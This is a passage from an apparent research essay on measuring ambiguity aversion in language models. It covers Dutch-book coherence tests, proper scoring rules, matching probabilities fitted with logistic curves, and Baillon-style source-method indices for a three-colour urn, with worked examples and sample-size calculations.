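
Other researchers have tested whether models' probabilities are consistent on questions unrelated to urns. Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that models' judgments were often incoherent, with systematic errors resembling those of people. Models have changed a great deal since then, and results from 2026 tests are more mixed.

Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain review score. They checked the answers for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, suppose exactly one of red and black will be drawn, and someone gives red a probability of 0.6 and black 0.5. If they buy a $1 ticket on each color at those prices, they spend $1.10 and collect exactly $1. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios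 produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom.

The losses in this test are hypothetical, because the models only stated probabilities and never traded. The calculation assumes that anyone who states 0.5 will buy or sell a ticket at $0.50. But an ambiguity-averse chooser can state probabilities that add up to 1 and still refuse to pay $0.50 for a ticket on either colour.

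Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a more demanding identity, the law of total probability. For an urn that someone filled with either 15 or 35 red balls out of 50, it says that

P(red) = P(15 red) × 0.3 + P(35 red) × 0.7.

This is the average that the smooth chooser computes. Potash asked seven models for the overall probability and for each part in separate calls. The problems included judging from a news source's record whether it is careful. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

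The models had much less trouble with simple sums. Each model's probabilities for the possible hidden causes typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, even when they came from separate calls. This can be consistent with the Dutch books, because Filbry and colleagues tested older models on forecasts with no answer to calculate, and in principle even a tiny error in a sum creates a Dutch book. The urn is more like Potash's problems, so a current frontier model was very likely to give probabilities for red and black that add up to 1, as 0.5 and 0.5 do.

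A model whose probabilities are coherent at one moment may still update them incoherently. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule, a departure they call the information processing gap. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, it compares a model's stated posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Some ways of presenting evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. That is a weak reason to favour the heuristic for an urn, where anyone can work out the chance of each draw by counting the balls in a given mix.

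### Paying for honest answers

Economists often pay people for accurate probabilities. Under a quadratic scoring rule, someone who reports *r* for red receives $1 minus the squared error: 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the ball is red and 1 − *r*² if it is black. If their credence is *p*, the expected payment is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so the best choice is *r* = *p*. Rules with this property are called proper.

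The argument assumes that the person maximizes expected money, which is awkward in a study of ambiguity. A maxmin chooser whose range for the probability of red runs from 0.4 to 0.8 has a worst-case expected payment of $0.72 if it reports the midpoint, 0.6. Reporting 0.5 pays $0.75 whichever colour comes out, and every other report has a lower worst case. The rule therefore gives this chooser a reason to report 0.5 even though its range is centred on 0.6.

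With a language model, it is unclear whether the payment matters at all. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that human studies can assume people prefer more money to less, whereas any particular assumption about a model's preferences is hard to justify. They add that it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A prompt can promise a dollar, but the model receives nothing. The promise may still change the answer, as any added sentence may, but this wouldn't show that the new number is more honest.

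An experimenter could compare the quadratic rule with a promise to pay more for higher numbers. If the promise raises the model's reports, the model is responding to the described incentive. That would be some reason to think it responds to the quadratic rule too, although it could also be treating both as instructions. Training a model on a scoring rule is different because the score changes the model itself, but the result then describes the retrained model rather than the original. The $30 prize in the urn bet has the same weakness as the promised payments, because the model never collects it.

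### One conversation or two

Yamin and colleagues ask models for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so that neither answer can influence the other. This requires leaving each answer out of the prompt for the other. Kumaran and colleagues collected confidence ratings in a separate pass, but they included the model's previous answer in the prompt. This suits a study of the model's confidence in that answer, but it would spoil a comparison between a probability and a bet.

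Filbry and colleagues found that when they asked for related probabilities within one dialogue, Dutch books fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that models have learned the elementary rules but lack a lasting representation shared across chats. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the order of the questions substantially affected the probabilities that models gave after seeing evidence, more than it did for people.

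Agreement between the stated probability and the bet is therefore less informative when the model gives both in a shared context. When it gives them in separate contexts, some of the disagreement may be noise. In Potash's results, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's remained. An urn study also needs several wordings of both the probability question and the bet, so that the experimenter can see whether the difference remains after averaging.

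Running both designs helps explain why a model states 0.5 in one context and refuses the unknown urn in another. If the conflict disappears when the two questions share a context, in either order, the model may be adjusting its second answer to fit its first. If, in a single reply, the model assigns 0.5 to both colours and still rejects the unknown urn for a known urn with one winning ball fewer than half, variation between runs cannot explain the conflict, but the model may still be repeating the textbook story.

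## Matching probabilities: finding the known chance a model treats as equal

If a model gives red a probability of 0.5 but refuses to bet on the unknown urn, the refusal doesn't show how strongly it prefers the known urn. An experimenter can measure that preference as a probability by reducing the number of winning balls in the known urn until the model no longer prefers either urn. The known chance of winning at that point is the bet's matching probability. For example, if a model is indifferent between betting on red from the unknown urn and from a known urn with 21 red balls out of 50, its matching probability for red is 0.42.

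Subtracting the matching probability from the stated probability gives the judgment-choice gap. If this model says 0.5, the gap is 0.08.

### Why attitudes to risk cancel

The experimenter could instead ask how much money the model would accept in place of the bet, but a low price for the unknown urn may reflect an ordinary dislike of risk. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of money values a 0.5 chance of $30 at 0.5 × √30, which is the utility of $7.50. They would accept $7.50 in place of a bet on the half-red urn, where the chance is known.

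Matching probabilities avoid this problem, as Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, proved with a few lines of algebra. Let *P* be the chooser's belief that the ball is red, let *w* be the function that weights known chances, and let *v* be the source function for the unknown urn. The two bets are worth

- *v*(*P*) × *u*($30) + (1 − *v*(*P*)) × *u*($0) from the unknown urn, and
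- *w*(*q*) × *u*($30) + (1 − *w*(*q*)) × *u*($0) from a known urn with a chance *q* of winning.

At the matching probability the two values are equal, so their difference is zero:

(*v*(*P*) − *w*(*q*)) × (*u*($30) − *u*($0)) = 0.

The second bracket is positive, so the first must be zero. That leaves *v*(*P*) = *w*(*q*), and utility has dropped out.

The matching probability *q* is the known chance that gets the same weight as the unknown event. For a chooser who considers the colours equally likely, *q* differs from 0.5 only if the two urns get different weights, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure *u* or *w*.

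The proof requires both bets to have the same two prizes. It also implies that the size of the winning prize doesn't matter, which an experimenter can check by replacing $30 with $3 or $3,000 in both bets.

The belief *P* does not cancel, so a low matching probability for red alone could still come from a pessimistic prior about red rather than from ambiguity aversion. The procedure must therefore measure matching probabilities for both colours.

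### From people to models

Dimmock and colleagues measured matching probabilities in a representative sample of Dutch households. Each urn held 100 balls, purple or yellow, and a winning draw paid €15. If a subject chose the known urn when it was half purple, the next question offered one with only 25 purple balls. If the subject chose the unknown urn, the next known urn had more purple balls. The questions continued until the subject clicked "Indifferent", for at most six rounds. The average matching probability among the 666 subjects in the final sample was 0.40.

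This kind of search is economical with people, who get tired, but one careless answer sends it in the wrong direction. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, so an experimenter can test every level instead:

1. Describe two urns of 50 balls each, name red as the winning colour and $30 as the prize, and ask for one letter, A or B.
2. Vary the number of red balls in the known urn from 15 to 35, which gives 21 levels and known chances from 0.30 to 0.70.
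3. Send the prompt for each level 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. List the known urn first, as option A, in ten of them and second, as option B, in the other ten.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the share of answers that choose the known urn at each level.
5. Find the number of red balls at which the curve crosses 50%, and divide it by 50.
6. Repeat all of this with black as the winning colour, varying the number of black balls.

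This takes 420 answers for each colour. The prompt leaves out the "Indifferent" button because a third option can affect the choice between the other two. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios and found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two in every model, though only slightly in some.

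The logistic curve has the form

share choosing the known urn = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*q* − *m*))),

where *q* is the known chance, *m* is the matching probability and *s* is the steepness. Buchanan and Foster give a reason for using it. When a model answers with a single token, it assigns a score to each possible token and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They show that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice, in which the log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature. The curve is therefore logistic if the difference in scores rises in a straight line with the known chance. That condition is an assumption about the model being tested. The argument also covers only single-token answers, so for a model that reasons before it answers, the logistic shape is just a convenient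 approximation.

### A worked example

Suppose the curve for red crosses 50% at 21 balls and each extra red ball adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the known urn.

| Red balls in the known urn | Known chance | Share choosing the known urn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 17 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 19 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 21 | 0.42 | 50% |
| 23 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 27 | 0.54 | 95% |

The matching probability is 21/50 = 0.42. In separate conversations, the model's stated probability for red is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08.

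The interpretation of this gap depends on the black curve. If that curve also crosses at 21 balls, the gap is 0.08 for both colours, and no single prior fits the bets. If it crosses at 29, the gap for black is −0.08 and the two gaps average zero. The model then bets like someone who thinks red has probability 0.42, so its bets probably did not reflect the 0.5 it stated.

The gap also depends on which probability the experimenter asked for. The suspicious chooser also has a matching probability of 0.42 for both colours. Its gap is 0.08 when measured from P(red) but zero when measured from P(win), so it makes sense to compute both gaps.

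A model whose matching probability never changes will still sometimes make choices that contradict it. Dimmock and colleagues had their subjects choose again with the known urn's chance of winning set 20% above or below their matching probability. When the known urn was better than the match, 19.7% still chose the unknown urn, and when it was worse, 34.1% still chose the known one. A programming error inflated both rates by making some of these questions too similar to earlier ones. In the table, the counts about 20% above and below the match are 25 and 17 balls, and the model's choices contradict its matching probability 12% of the time at each.

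### How many answers the gap requires

The error in a matching probability depends on both the number of answers and the steepness of the curve. With 100 answers at 21 balls, the share choosing the known urn has a standard error of 5 percentage points. In the example, the share rises by about 12.5 points per ball near the crossing, so the error is 0.4 of a ball, or 0.008 in the matching probability. If the share rose by only 2.5 points per ball, the same 100 answers would give an error of two balls, or 0.04.

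With 20 answers at each of the 21 levels, the standard error is about 0.007 for the steep curve and 0.024 for the flat one. Both are small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.08 from zero.

An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of no more than about 0.029. That takes 14 answers per level, or 294 per colour, with the flat curve. With the steep curve it takes only one or two per level, although the usual formulas are unreliable with so few answers. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 16 times as many answers, or more than 4,700 per colour with the flat curve.

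These figures assume that the model always states 0.5. If its stated probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.01. Combined with the standard error of 0.007 from the steep curve, this gives a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap.

Statistical software usually fits an intercept and a slope, and the matching probability is minus the intercept divided by the slope. Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion is also a ratio, and they compute its standard error with an approximation, the delta method. The approximation fails when the slope is close to zero. A model that chooses the known urn 60% of the time at every level has no matching probability, even if the software reports one.

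At a temperature of zero, the answers hardly vary and the curve becomes a step. The step shows only which two levels the crossing lies between, which gives the matching probability to within 0.02. If the model answers with a single token, lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper without moving the crossing. In a reasoning model, temperature also affects the reasoning, so the crossing could move.

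### Telling a tie-breaker from an ambiguity-averse model

An indifferent model that breaks ties towards the known urn stops choosing it at 24 balls. Its measured crossing lies between 24 and 25 balls, so its matching probability is between 0.48 and 0.50. If it states a probability of 0.5, the stated and matching probabilities differ by at most 0.02. The model in the worked example, however, still prefers the known urn at 24, 23 and 22 balls.

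*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested almost always chose the known urn. That urn always held 25 red and 25 black balls, so the result could come from strong ambiguity aversion or from a tendency to break ties in favor of the known urn.

A small bonus for choosing the unknown option also removes the tie. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) paid €10.20 for a winning bet on an unknown bag of coloured chips and €10 for one on a known bag. Half of the 84 people who faced a single choice still bet on the known bag, so tie-breaking can't explain their choices. The bonus can't be used to find a matching probability, though, because that requires equal prizes.

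The 50-ball urn is too coarse to identify weak aversion. The smooth chooser with the square-root function has a matching probability of 0.479, or just under 24 balls, while the tie-breaker's crossing is just above 24. With 1,000 balls in each urn, the two choosers are easy to tell apart, because the tie-breaker switches at 499 winning balls and the smooth chooser keeps choosing the known urn down to 479.

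A model may also favour whichever option states its odds in figures, strongly enough to affect choices that are not ties. In the worked example, a fixed bonus of 2 in the log odds would move the crossing from 25 balls to 21 and produce exactly the curve in the table. To check for this, the experimenter can replace the unknown urn with one that holds "as many red balls as black ones", which has a known chance of 0.5 but no figures in its description. If this urn's matching probability is also 0.42, the gap between 0.42 and 0.5 is not due to ambiguity.

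### Position, wording and repeated switching

Many models favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter attached to it. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over which of the two matters more, and cites a finding that 43 models preferred the letter A even when researchers shuffled the options. So if A always stands for the known urn, changing the order may not remove this bias. The procedure above gives the letter A to whichever urn comes first, so swapping the urns balances both effects.

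The bias is strongest when a model finds the two options equally good. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio under two letters, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several other models put almost all their probability on one letter. Yet after correction for position, all twelve models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in the bias, because either letter leads to the same portfolio. But it is a serious problem for measuring a matching probability, because the experimenter is looking for the point at which the model finds the two options equally good.

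A model might choose the known urn at 17 or more balls when that urn comes first, but only at 26 or more when it comes second. Across both orders combined, it then chooses the known urn exactly 50% of the time at every level from 17 to 25, so a single curve has no clear crossing. Fitting a separate curve to each order gives crossings at 16.5 and 25.5 balls, with a midpoint of 21. The midpoint is correct only if position adds the same amount to the log odds in both orders, and with a difference this large it is better to report both crossings. If the model's scores are available, the experimenter can cancel a constant bonus for A by taking the difference in log odds between A and B in each order, subtracting one from the other and halving the result, as Buchanan and Foster do.

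Using separate contexts doesn't prevent position bias or sensitivity to wording. Buchanan and Foster found that the preferences they measured changed with the prompt. Sending one wording thousands of times gives a precise result for that wording only. If eight wordings produce matching probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average is about 0.018, and collecting more answers to each wording barely reduces it.

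Another problem is that a model may switch between the urns more than once. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave three older models ordered lists of lotteries and inferred their preferences from the point at which each model switched from one column to the other. They kept each list within a single session, so the model's earlier answers stayed in its context and could help it answer consistently. With separate contexts, one run may choose the known urn at 20 balls and another the unknown urn at 22, but the logistic curve accounts for this ordinary noise.

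A share that falls as the known urn improves is more worrying. A model that has learned the textbook example might choose the known urn 95% of the time at 25 balls and only 60% at 26. A logistic curve would smooth over this spike, so the experimenter should look at the raw shares before trusting the fit. If the share never crosses 50% between 15 and 35 balls, the grid needs to be wider. Until it is widened, the experimenter can report only that the matching probability is "below 0.30" or "above 0.70".

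### Hypothetical prizes and hedging

Dimmock and colleagues paid half their sample according to one randomly selected choice and told the other half that the prizes were hypothetical. Their overall index of ambiguity aversion averaged 0.12 with real prizes and 0.07 with hypothetical ones. Almost all of the difference came from people with little education. In the hypothetical group, less trusting people also appeared more averse to ambiguity, which suggests that suspicion affected the results.

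With a model there is no paid group for comparison, whether or not the contexts are separate, and the human result doesn't show which way the lack of payment would bias a model's answers. Changing the size of the prize at least tests whether the amount matters. If the matching probability is 0.42 for $30 and 0.30 for $3,000, the cancellation in the proof does not hold for that model.

Paying people for one randomly selected choice can hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone bets on red in one question and on blue in another, and a coin toss decides which question counts. Choosing the unknown bag both times is then like picking the colour by coin toss, which wins with probability 0.5 whatever the bag contains. An ambiguity-averse person who notices this can safely choose the unknown bag twice, and will appear indifferent to ambiguity.

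Baillon and colleagues tested whether this happens. Of the people who made a single choice, 50% showed strict ambiguity aversion. When others had to choose a bag for each colour, with one choice paid at random, the figure fell to 28.7% if the paid choice was selected before subjects chose and 25.3% if it was selected after the draw. Subjects who made two choices did not make all four possible combinations equally often. They would have if they had chosen by coin flip, which would also produce rates of 50% for one choice and 25% for two. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions as one combined problem. A smaller follow-up during the pandemic, with 215 subjects, found a weaker effect that was not significant at the 5% level.

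Studies that pay for one randomly selected choice may therefore underestimate people's ambiguity aversion. This hedge was harder to use in Dimmock and colleagues' original questions about the two-colour urn, because the winning colour stayed the same throughout the search.

The objection doesn't apply to a model that gets each bet in a new conversation. The prompt names the colour and mentions no other question, so the model has nothing to combine the bet with. The objection would apply if the experimenter put the red and black questions into one prompt and promised to pay for one of them, chosen at random.

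## Source-method indices: measuring aversion without knowing the belief

The judgment-choice gap is only as reliable as the stated probability used to calculate it. If a model gives 0.5 because that is its default answer, subtracting a matching probability from 0.5 tells us little. Economists face a similar problem when they study bets on share prices or the weather, because they don't know people's beliefs about them. They solved it by choosing sets of bets for which the beliefs cancel out. The calculation uses only matching probabilities, so nobody has to state a number.

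### The source method

The idea grew out of the source method, which Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues presented in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2010, final version 2011). A source is a group of events that come from the same mechanism, such as the possible draws from one urn. In Ellsberg's task, probabilities can explain people's choices within each urn but not between the two. The source method therefore keeps the probabilities but lets their weight in choice depend on the source.

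One of the sources in the experiments was the temperature in Paris on a given day. The procedure for such a source has five steps:

1. Find the temperature at which the person is indifferent between betting on a colder day and betting on a warmer one. Each side then has probability 0.5.
2. Split each side in the same way to get events with probability 1/4, and split the outer ones again to get 1/8.
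3. For each of several events, find the sure amount that the person values as much as a bet on it.
4. Turn these amounts into weights, correcting for the person's utility of money. If utility is proportional to money, someone who would accept €400 in place of a bet that pays €1,000 gives the event a weight of 0.4.
5. Plot the weights against the probabilities. The resulting curve is the source function.

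For an urn, the symmetry of the colours can replace the first two steps, and the experimenter can check that symmetry by testing whether bets on different colours are worth the same.

The probabilities in this method are inferred from choices and add up to 1 by construction, whereas the probabilities people state often do not. The two-stage model of Fox and Tversky starts from stated judgments instead, and the two methods can describe the same person differently. Suppose someone gives red and black a probability of 0.4 each and values a bet on either colour like a bet with a known 0.4 chance of winning. In the two-stage model, the low value comes from pessimistic beliefs, which the person treats like known chances. In the source method, it comes from the person's attitude to the source, because the two colours are equally attractive, so each has probability 0.5, and the source function lowers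 0.5 to 0.4.

A choice-based probability of 0.5 is weak evidence about credence. The suspicious chooser, who thinks either bet has a 0.42 chance of winning, is also indifferent between the colours, so the source method would assign each colour 0.5.

To summarize a source function, Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted a straight line, τ + σ*P*, to the weights for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. From the line they computed two numbers:

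- the aversion index, *b* = 1 − 2τ − σ, and
- the insensitivity index, *a* = 1 − σ.

If the line is low throughout, *b* is positive. If it is flat, so that a likely event gets only slightly more weight than an unlikely one, *a* is close to 1.

### Six bets on a three-colour urn

Estimating a source function takes many questions. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2016 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2018) presents a shorter method that needs only three events, exactly one of which will happen.

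An urn with red, black and yellow balls in unknown proportions provides them. The experimenter finds a matching probability for each single colour and for each pair, where a bet on "red or black" wins if either colour comes out. Let *s* be the average for the three single colours and *c* the average for the three pairs. Then

*b* = 1 − *c* − *s* and *a* = 3 × (1/3 − (*c* − *s*)).

Take someone with any fixed prior who weights known and unknown chances alike. Each matching probability then equals the prior probability of winning. The three single-colour probabilities add up to 1, so *s* = 1/3. Each colour belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pair probabilities add up to 2 and *c* = 2/3. This gives

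*b* = 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 0 and *a* = 3 × (1/3 − 1/3) = 0.

The probabilities of the three pairs add up to 2 however lopsided the prior is. For example, if red has probability 0.7, black 0.2 and yellow 0.1, the pairs have probabilities of 0.9 (red or black), 0.8 (red or yellow) and 0.3 (black or yellow).

The difference *c* − *s* is how much a second winning colour adds to a bet's value, measured in probability. A chooser who treats every bet on the urn as fifty-fifty has *s* = *c* = 0.5, so *b* is 0 and *a* is 1. This chooser overvalues single colours and undervalues pairs, but on average it is not averse to ambiguity. If *a* is above 1, the chooser values a bet less when more colours win, which is a mistake under any theory of ambiguity.

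### Two worked cases

Suppose a model has *s* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.58. Then

*b* = 1 − 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.12 and *a* = 3 × (1/3 − 0.28) = 0.16.

A fixed additive prior cannot produce these values unless the model also has an attitude to ambiguity. The line through the two averages has slope 0.84 and intercept 0.02. It is 0.03 below the probability at 1/3 and 0.09 below it at 2/3, but above any probability smaller than 0.125. If the line also describes this model's choices about rarer events, the model will prefer the unknown urn when betting on events with probabilities below 0.125.

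One theory that fits is a generalization of maxmin in which the chooser gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. Each prior in the set mixes a baseline prior, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) explains that *a* then equals ε and *b* equals (2α − 1)ε. The model in the example has ε = 0.16 and α = 0.875, so its set of priors is fairly narrow and the worst case gets most of the weight.

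Now take a chooser who thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has removed every ball that would win the bet. This bet-dependent suspicion cuts each chance of winning by a tenth. With symmetrical colours, a single colour is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 and a pair is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60. The indices are

*b* = 1 − 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.10 and *a* = 3 × (1/3 − 0.30) = 0.10.

This chooser maximizes expected utility and has no attitude to ambiguity, yet both indices are positive. The cancellation requires all six probabilities to come from one distribution, but here the distribution changes with the bet. When the bet is on red, the suspicious chooser gives red a probability of 0.30 and each other colour 0.35. When the bet is on black, it gives black 0.30. The three single-colour probabilities therefore add up to 0.90 instead of 1.

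A maxmin chooser with ε = 0.1 and the same symmetrical baseline makes the same choices as the suspicious chooser. It values a red bet by its worst case, which gives a weight of 0.9 to the baseline and 0.1 to an urn with no red balls. The suspicious chooser believes this urn has a 10% chance of being real, while the maxmin chooser uses it only to value the bet, and no set of matching probabilities can reveal that difference.

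The values in the first case don't rule out suspicion either. A chooser who thinks 10% of single-colour bets and 13% of pair bets are rigged to lose would also have *s* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.58. But if the colours are symmetrical, suspicion can only lower a matching probability, so it can't raise *s* above 1/3. With *s* = 0.36 and *c* = 0.56, for example, *b* is 0.08 and *a* is 0.40. Beliefs about rigging could explain those numbers only if the chooser thought the experimenter helped people who bet on one colour and cheated people who bet on two.

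### What two colours leave out

With a two-colour urn, the aversion index is

*b* = 1 − *m*(red) − *m*(black),

where *m* is the matching probability. If both are 0.42, *b* is 0.16, and if they are 0.42 and 0.58, it is 0. Whenever the stated probabilities of red and black add up to 1, *b* is also the sum of the two judgment-choice gaps. It makes no difference whether the model says 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.7 and 0.3, because the stated numbers drop out of the sum.

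The two-colour urn gives no value for *a*, because every bet wins on exactly one of the two colours. Two models can therefore have the same matching probability of 0.42 for an event with probability 0.5 but differ in *a*. A model with the line 0.84*P* has *a* = 0.16, and a model with the line 0.17 + 0.5*P* has *a* = 0.50. For an event with probability 0.1, their matching probabilities are 0.084 and 0.22, so the first model avoids ambiguous bets on unlikely events and the second prefers them.

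Like the six-bet version, the two-colour index cannot rule out suspicion. It also does not separate how uncertain the mix seems from how much the chooser dislikes that uncertainty. According to *Belief hedges*, *b* in the smooth model is approximately the variance of the chance of winning times a measure of φ's curvature. For the square-root chooser who considers 0.3 red and 0.7 red, the variance is 0.04 and the curvature at 0.5 is 1, so *b* is approximately 0.04; the exact value is 0.042. If the variance were half as large and φ twice as curved, the index would be almost the same.

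### Belief hedges

A belief hedge is a set of bets in which unknown beliefs cancel out, not something the chooser does to reduce uncertainty. Baillon and colleagues require each colour to win in exactly half of the bets. They define a bet's size as the share of colours that win, and require the sizes of the bets in which a colour wins to add up to the same total for every colour. In the six-bet design, red, black and yellow each win in three bets, with sizes of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3.

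The general formulas are

*b* = 1 − 2 × (average matching probability) and *a* = 1 − (covariance of matching probability and size) / (variance of size).

Baillon and colleagues proved that both indices are zero for every ambiguity-neutral chooser if and only if the bets form a belief hedge. The six-bet design is the smallest belief hedge. With more colours, they recommend betting on each colour and its complement, which takes eight bets for four colours and sixteen for eight.

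The cancellation fails if a bet is dropped. If a model refuses to answer about "black or yellow" and the experimenter averages the remaining pairs, *c* is 0.85 for the chooser with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formulas then give *b* = −0.18 and *a* = −0.55, although the chooser is neutral.

The indices also depend on which events are chosen. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, 30 of 90 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Baillon and colleagues imagine numbering the balls, with the red ones first. Bets on red, on odd-numbered non-red balls and on even-numbered non-red balls then all have known chances, so both indices should be zero. Bets on red, black and yellow give different values. An index therefore describes a set of events, and it gives a stable description of a source only if different ways of dividing up the source give similar values.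 Baillon and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, every division gives exactly the same indices only when matching probabilities lie on a straight line.

Very unlikely events often don't fit the line. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) found that people overweighted such events and gave them more weight alone than as parts of larger events. About a third of the subjects behaved almost neutrally toward ambiguity. *Belief hedges* recommends using events with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

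Baillon and others have since extended the idea of a source with a theory that formally defines sources as collections of events and allows attitudes to differ between them. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) describes this theory and applies a related idea to finance. It requires a risk measure to treat two investments with the same estimated distribution of losses alike only if both depend on events whose probabilities are well established.

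### Values measured in people

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the source method on 67 students with two urns of eight balls. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours. The unknown urn could hold several balls of some colours and none of others. Winning bets on one to seven colours paid €25. A second experiment, with 62 students, used the Paris temperature, the temperature in a remote country and the French share index, with prizes of up to €1,000.

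| Sample | Source | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 67 students | Known urn | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| | Unknown urn | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, real-payment group of 31 students | Known chances | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| | Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| | French share index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| | Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Baillon and colleagues, control group of 42 students | Dutch share index | 0.15 | −0.07 |

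The values from Abdellaoui and colleagues include each person's treatment of known chances, so the relevant figure is the difference from the known source. In the urn experiment, this difference was 0.12 and significant for both indices. The last row comes from matching probabilities, which already include that comparison.

The weights differed most between the urns for likely events. A bet on seven of the eight colours had an average weight of 0.87 in the known urn and 0.75 in the unknown one. A bet on four colours, with a probability of 0.5, had weights of 0.50 and 0.46, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level. An experiment with only two colours would have tested only this probability and missed most of the effect.

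Half of the students in the second experiment made hypothetical choices. Their answers were noisier, and their source functions did not differ significantly between sources.

In the study of the Dutch share index, students bet €20 on whether the index would fall by more than 0.2%, rise by more than 0.2% or do neither during the session. The control group slightly preferred ambiguity, though the result was only marginally significant. Other students had 25 seconds for each choice. Five of the 104 students missed a deadline, leaving 99 in the analysis. The time limit raised *a* to 0.34 but had no significant effect on *b*. Baillon and colleagues take this as support for reading *a* as a measure of understanding and *b* as a measure of taste.

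Baillon and colleagues also suggest that a lack of suspicion may help explain why these students were not averse to ambiguity, since an experimenter can't rig a stock exchange. Dimmock and colleagues found a higher value, 0.12, with urns and real prizes, which would fit this explanation. But the two studies sampled different populations, so the comparison is weak evidence that suspicion raises *b*.

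### Running the six bets on a language model

For a language model, the prompt can describe an urn of 50 balls, each red, black or yellow, without saying how many there are of each. It should not use Ellsberg's three-colour urn, because the share of red balls in that urn is known and the model has probably read about it. The comparison urn, whose contents are known, can hold from 7 to 27 winning balls for a bet on one colour and from 23 to 43 for a bet on two. There are three bets of each kind, and asking each bet 20 times at each of the 21 levels takes 2,520 answers, all in fresh conversations.

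If every matching probability has a standard error of 0.024, as with the flat curve in the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.020 for *b* and 0.059 for *a*. The insensitivity index, *a*, is three times as noisy because its formula multiplies the difference by 3. This run would easily detect a *b* of 0.10 but would often miss an *a* of the same size. Detecting an *a* of 0.10 with 80% probability would take about 55 answers per level, or nearly 7,000 in all.

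Variation between runs can also distort *a*. Suppose a model gives one colour a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each, but picks the favoured colour at random in each run. Red then has a probability of 0.15 in two runs out of three, so the share of runs in which the model chooses the known urn crosses 50% at a known chance of 0.15. For a pair of colours, it crosses at 0.85. The aversion index is still 1 − 0.85 − 0.15 = 0, because each pair is the complement of a single colour and the errors cancel. The insensitivity index is 3 × (1/3 − 0.70) = −1.1, although the model is neutral in every run. An experimenter who finds a strongly negative *a* should check the raw choice shares for steps before concluding that the model is unusually sensitive to likelihood.

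The test also needs a control for wording. "Red or black" and "any colour except yellow" describe the same bet, so if a model's choices differ between the two wordings, it has no single matching probability for that pair of colours. The earlier check with a known urn described in words also applies here, with equal numbers of the three colours.

The same formulas also work on stated probabilities. The experimenter asks for P(win) on each of the six bets and computes *s* and *c* from the answers. A suspicious model that reports its beliefs accurately states 0.30 for single colours and 0.60 for pairs, so its stated indices are both 0.10, the same as those from its bets. A smooth chooser, or a two-stage chooser who gives the unknown urn less weight, states 1/3 and 2/3, so its stated indices are zero even though its betting indices are not. A maxmin chooser that reports its worst case still looks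 like a suspicious model. A model that answers 0.5 to everything has a stated *a* of 1.

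## Human experiments that recorded judgments and bets

Psychologists and economists have long asked people for both a probability and a bet on the same event. In several experiments in *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991), people gave two events the same probability but preferred to bet on one of them, often the more ambiguous one.

### Equal confidence, unequal bets

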